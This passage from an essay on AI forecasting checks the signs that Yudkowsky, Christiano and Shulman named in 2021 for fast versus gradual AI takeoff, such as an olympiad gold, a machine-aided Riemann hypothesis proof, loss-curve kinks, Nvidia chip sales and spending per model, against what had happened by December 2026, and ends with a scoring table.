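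Christiano had agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, a factor of two, if he won. Based on this result alone, a reader who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts about twice as much as Christiano's. But both had thought a gold medal unlikely, so a forecaster who gave it a 50 percent chance would have done better than either of them.

Yudkowsky suggested the other mathematical sign, a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread. He said it would sound more like his world if the proof came before AI had raised world growth. In Christiano's story, AI advances because it makes money that pays for better AI, and a proof about primes earns nothing, while in Yudkowsky's the proof could simply happen along the way. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world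 growth of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40 percent if the end was five years away, and 65 percent if it was further off.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November 2026, while world economic growth was still ordinary. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day. The proof was not fully automated. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting, then moving to one where he hoped to combine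 two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step near the end.

This is weaker evidence than the olympiad. The ratio of the two men's probabilities favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and the probabilities had different conditions attached. Two days after giving his estimate, Christiano also said that a proof would not surprise him much, because formal mathematics was somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do and there was already an obvious way to approach it.

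### Sudden breaks on programming and Putnam problems

Shulman's sign was more demanding. On 21 September he told Yudkowsky that they would be in the Eliezerverse if they saw "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates in which the typical entrant scores one or two points out of 120. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It usually falls smoothly as developers use more computation, and a kink is a point where it suddenly starts to fall faster. Shulman added that the kink must come from one local discovery with a much bigger effect than the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all language models, and not from larger inputs.

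Yudkowsky was surprised that the other side offered this. He thought a discovery not much bigger than the Transformer could make loss drop sharply, but agreed that such drops were much more likely on his view. He would not predict them for the following three years in particular.

On 24 September, Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever idea helped more than using four times as much computation. He had just looked up the original Transformer results and found larger gains than he expected, about a hundredfold for English to German translation and tenfold for English to French. He thought such gains would shrink as more people worked on a problem, to less than twofold for the work that leads directly to transformative AI.

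AI progress in mathematics soon outpaced forecasts. In early 2021 the best language models solved 7 percent of the MATH test, a set of school competition problems that Cotra had proposed for the bets. That summer, professional forecasters hired by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected 13 percent by mid-2022 and 52 percent by mid-2025. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent in June 2022. Yudkowsky would easily have won a bet against those forecasters, but Google got this result by training a very large language model on more scientific text and taking the most common answer from many attempts, which hardly counts as a new principle. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human had scored 90.

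AI improved as fast at programming. SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best model fixed 2 percent of them in October 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81 percent of a checked and somewhat easier subset in November 2025.

### Reasoning models

The best candidate for a single discovery is the reasoning model. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, until it learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the AIME, an American qualifying exam for the math olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent.

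The step was also cheap. DeepSeek estimated that the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model, and the AIME score rose from 39 to 80 percent. That is close to what Shulman described, a large jump without a large increase in inputs. His description was incomplete, though, because a reasoning model uses far more computation for each answer.

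Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, on some tests, reasoning training improved results about as much as using ten times the computation in the earlier stage of training would have. That is about the same gain as the Transformer brought. Shulman's sign was a gain much larger than the Transformer's, so this jump was too small to count. The estimated gain was still larger than the fourfold gain that Christiano had said would surprise him.

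This jump doesn't appear in loss graphs, which usually plot pretraining loss, measured on the base model before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures in which GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

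### The kink of 2026

A kink in a loss graph for programming appeared five years after Shulman named it as a sign. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own systems that the models had never seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast.

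It is unclear whether the kink meets Shulman's conditions. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes it to a series of ordinary improvements that came late. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI then had a backlog of computing power to use.

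By a rough estimate, two years of missed progress at the old rate would lower the loss by 0.044. It has fallen by about 0.12 since February, so ordinary catching up may not explain the whole kink. But the old rate includes the years when OpenAI was stuck, so it understates ordinary progress. Catching up probably explains much of the kink, though public data can't show how much.

The most direct statement about inputs comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz (2026)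 quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also attributes a large part of the recent speed-up to more efficient use of computation.

So Shulman's condition about inputs is nearly met for single training runs. But Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies used far more of it for experiments. Algorithmic progress also need not come from one discovery. Shulman and Christiano expected many small improvements that add up quickly.

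Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better model designs. They took the published recipe for building a model and the best public training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model on every combination. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Christiano would have been surprised by a fourfold gain from a single idea, and six years of published design changes together gave less than that. The experiment was small, used easy tests and covered only pretraining, so it can't rule out a secret breakthrough at a leading company.

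### Why this sign is hard to score

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss data break their trend while two broad capability indexes do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. If so, a break in the loss trend may mean little for what the finished model can do.

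According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan warned that developers can also shift the loss through their choices about training and the format of the test text. Each company measures its own models with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but not their levels.

People also disagree about what caused the kinks in the capability indexes. Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began that year, nostalgebraist attributes this to OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the later change, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast now as before 2024, but each company's models have sped up only once. nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique reached Anthropic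 a year later.

METR examined Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even for the people who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible readings. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the public graph and found that one jump, when Anthropic moved to a larger family of models, plus a line 1.63 times as steep, fits it quite well. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes the problem well.

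The two sides also disagreed about a much simpler case. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play and, by one estimate, improved on the previous best fourfold. Yudkowsky thought it might falsify Christiano's view outright. Christiano replied that results on the test had already improved about fourfold and twofold in earlier years, that few people had worked on it, and that he would be surprised only if DeepMind had tried as hard and failed. Yudkowsky answered that AGI might also come from an area where few people had tried hard.

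Christiano replied that anything close to transformative AI would attract more work than language models did in 2021. The language models of 2024 did attract more, so by this test reasoning models count against him in a way that EfficientZero did not. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, so a clearer case may still come.

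### Chips and the people who buy them

Shulman's forecasts were easier to check. He expected chip use to grow fast, the buyers to see a net gain, and spending on each model to keep rising, though more slowly than when a model cost under a million dollars. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was then worth more than twice as much as Intel. He said investors had already priced in more "crazy growth", and that another company might still overtake Nvidia.

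Chip sales grew as Shulman expected. Nvidia's data center sales rose from $2.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2021 to $51.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025, doubling every year on average. The company was worth about $530 billion when Shulman wrote, and its value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The week Shulman wrote, Yudkowsky had mused about letting his $6,000 retirement account follow Shulman's and Christiano's picks, so that he could watch their reasoning work. Invested in Nvidia shares, the account would have grown to more than $50,000 by then.

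This success doesn't distinguish the two views, though. Yudkowsky said the chip forecast was plausible on his view too, partly because the growth was already happening, and that a colleague who shared his outlook had also invested in AI companies. Christiano had suggested a better test would be AI companies worth tens of trillions of dollars, and Nvidia was still well short of that.

It is hard to say whether the buyers have gained. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. If everything they bought lasted five years, it would cost them $82 billion a year before electricity and staff. OpenAI, the biggest seller of AI services, was then taking in a little over $20 billion a year. This comparison understates the buyers' return, because some of the money paid for ordinary cloud services, buildings last much longer than five years,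 and AI also improves advertising and search, whose sales nobody counts as AI revenue. But the companies are still relying largely on future sales to justify the spending.

Spending per model rose and then slowed, as Shulman said it would. Yudkowsky put the cost of GPT-3 at about $12 million, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4 took around 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 operations suggests that the computation used for Anthropic's 2026 models grew by much less than that, over a longer time.

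### Fifty billion dollars and ten trillion

Yudkowsky named two spending levels that would count as evidence for Christiano's view. On 21 September he wrote that once spending on "particular AGI megaprojects" passed $50 billion, an observer should weakly start to favor that view, which he called the Paulverse. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, which makes it much stronger evidence than the olympiad, with its factor of two. The next day he restated both amounts as spending on a single model.

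Christiano used the $10 trillion figure differently, to mean total spending on developing transformative AI, including research, data centers and hardware factories. He expected several companies to share that spending. He thought a smaller total would make a sudden takeoff significantly more likely, presumably because a cheaper project would affect the economy less before it succeeded.

The wording matters a great deal now:

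| What one counts | Best available figures | Past $50 billion? | Past $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | Over $100 million for GPT-4; about $1 billion for models in training in mid-2024, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei | No | No |
| One company's or group's project | Stargate, the data center plan of OpenAI and its partners: $500 billion over four years, announced in January 2025 | Yes, as a plan | No |
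| Four large technology companies in one year | About $410 billion in 2025 | Yes | No |

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 also raised $81 billion for one company, so the evidence slightly supports Christiano under Yudkowsky's looser wording. It does not support him under the stricter wording, because even a model at ten times Amodei's figure would cost only $10 billion. Stargate also serves paying users, so counting all of it as money for AGI would be generous.

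If the four companies' spending kept growing by 65 percent a year, about as fast as it did in 2025, their total since the start of 2025 would pass Christiano's $10 trillion in 2030. That would show that his rough estimate for the whole effort was good, but it would not meet Yudkowsky's test, which a single project has to pass.

Christiano named signs for Yudkowsky's view that also concern money. One was AI good enough to replace programmers fully while investment in improving it stayed small, but investment has not stayed small. Another was a giant project in which a company like Google automates itself without a big economic effect outside the company. This partly describes 2026. AI writes most of the code at AI companies while GDP grows at its usual rate, but the same companies sell their models to outsiders and their revenue is growing fast.

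### GPT-4 and the trust in scaling laws

On the morning of 22 September, Yudkowsky worked out what he thought Christiano's view implied for GPT-4. GPT-3 was nearly a year and a half old and had commercial uses such as Codex, so someone ought to spend ten times as much on GPT-4, or $120 million. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, two years would multiply that by four, for a total factor of 40. Shulman corrected the efficiency figure. OpenAI had measured a doubling time of 16 months, so two years would bring a factor of 2^(24/16), or 2.8, for a total of about 30.

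To estimate what that meant for performance, Shulman pointed to a 2020 paper on scaling laws whose first author, Jared Kaplan, now speaks for Anthropic. It found that loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so a thirtyfold increase in computation lowers loss by about 16 percent (30^−0.05 ≈ 0.84). The formula doesn't predict what a model with 16 percent less loss would be like to talk to.

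Yudkowsky said he "would not be terribly surprised" if GPT-4 reached the benchmark scores projected on the graphs but still didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He again cited Moore's Law as a precedent. Shulman replied that researchers had also plotted benchmark results against people's ratings of how sensible the models were, and that the two were well correlated. He expected the correlation to continue.

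Yudkowsky also objected to how forecasters get credit for predicting that such trends will continue. Suppose one theory gives a trend a 95 percent chance of continuing for another step and a rival gives it 80 percent. Each time the trend continues, the evidence favors the first theory by a factor of 1.2, but if the trend breaks, the evidence favors the rival by a factor of four. The first theory therefore needs about eight successes to make up for one failure. Yudkowsky thought well of Shulman and Christiano but worried that their readers would be too impressed by the successes.

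GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Shulman was right about it. OpenAI said it had predicted the final loss from models trained with 10,000 times less computation. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of GPT-3.5, the improved successor to GPT-3, on 70 percent of prompts, and most users found it plainly smarter. GPT-4 was trained with about seventy times as much computation as GPT-3, which was within the hundredfold increase over which Shulman had said he trusted the trend.

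The match between loss and impressions weakened after that. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with far more computation than GPT-4, and its loss fell. But in OpenAI's own comparison, people preferred it to GPT-4o on only 57 percent of everyday questions, and despite its much smaller loss it scores 137 on the index, behind o3 at 149. Both men can claim some credit here. Yudkowsky had said that a breakdown was more likely somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Shulman had expected more trends to change further out, and had given a specific reason, that models would eventually extract nearly all the information in ordinary text.

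Yudkowsky also expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 to need a big change of architecture, and AGI to need at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four. Christiano expected that adding layers, and perhaps changing what the training rewards, would be enough. Reasoning models kept the Transformer and changed what the training rewards, which is closer to Christiano's forecast. But that change gave a bigger gain than he expected from any single idea.

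### Salaries and ten-trillion-parameter models

Cotra had also asked Yudkowsky whether pay for good hardware and software researchers would reach $20 million a year. He answered that the best and luckiest people already earned that much, and that he would concede a great victory to the Paulverse if ordinary, fairly good programmers did too.

Pay at the top of the market has gone far beyond $20 million a year. Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years comes to more than $60 million a year for one researcher. But the median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, so an ordinary programmer would need a 150-fold raise to reach $20 million. Yudkowsky's sign, which was about ordinary programmers, hasn't appeared, and he had already accepted very high pay for top researchers.

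She also asked whether someone would train a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-3 had 175 billion. Yudkowsky said of course someone would, because ten trillion had become a headline figure. He expected somebody to train a useless model of that size just to be first, using a cheap method called mixture of experts. The method uses only a small part of the network for each word. Cotra objected that such models use far less computation than their size suggests, so the scaling laws didn't apply to them, and Shulman agreed.

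Yudkowsky's point that headline parameter counts are a poor measure gained support within weeks. In October 2021 researchers at Alibaba described M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion parameters that they had trained on 512 chips in ten days. Few people outside the field heard of it. The episode also supports Cotra's and Shulman's point that computation is a better measure, so it barely helps to tell the two views apart.

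### The score in December 2026

Nearly all the signs were events that both sides thought possible, and they disagreed only about how likely each was. Most of the rows can therefore shift a reader's opinion a little but can't settle the argument.

| Sign | Whose view it favored | Did both sides allow for it? | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large kinks on programming or Putnam problems from one local discovery | Yudkowsky | No | Reasoning models in 2024 and a kink in OpenAI's loss in 2026, but no known discovery much bigger than the Transformer | Shulman's version not met; Christiano's fourfold limit probably broken |
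| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Yes, and both thought it unlikely | Happened in July 2025 | A factor of two for Yudkowsky |
| Riemann hypothesis proved before fast growth | Yudkowsky | Yes | Proved in November 2026, with a human guiding the search | Less than a factor of two for Yudkowsky |
| A company automates itself with little effect outside | Yudkowsky | Unclear | Partly true of AI companies | Leans to Yudkowsky |
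| Enormous growth in AI chip use | Shulman forecast it | Yes | Nvidia's data center sales rose 17-fold in four years | Shulman right; no help in choosing |
| Buyers of chips gain net value | Shulman forecast it | Yes | Unclear | Open |
| Rising spending per model | Shulman forecast it | Yes | Rose, then more slowly | Shulman right; no help in choosing |
| More than $50 billion on one AGI project | Christiano, weakly | Yes | Yes for company projects, no for a single model | A small point for Christiano at most |
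| $10 trillion on one AGI project | Christiano, strongly | Yes | No | Not met so far |
| GPT-4 on trend and clearly smarter in conversation | Shulman and Christiano | Yes | Happened in 2023; the link weakened by GPT-4.5 | Shulman right about GPT-4 |
| $20 million a year for ordinary programmers | Christiano | Yes | No; only for a few stars | Not met so far |
| A ten-trillion-parameter model | Neither | Yes | Happened in October 2021 | No help in choosing |
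| A factory that duplicates itself | Christiano | No | Nobody has built one | Not met so far |
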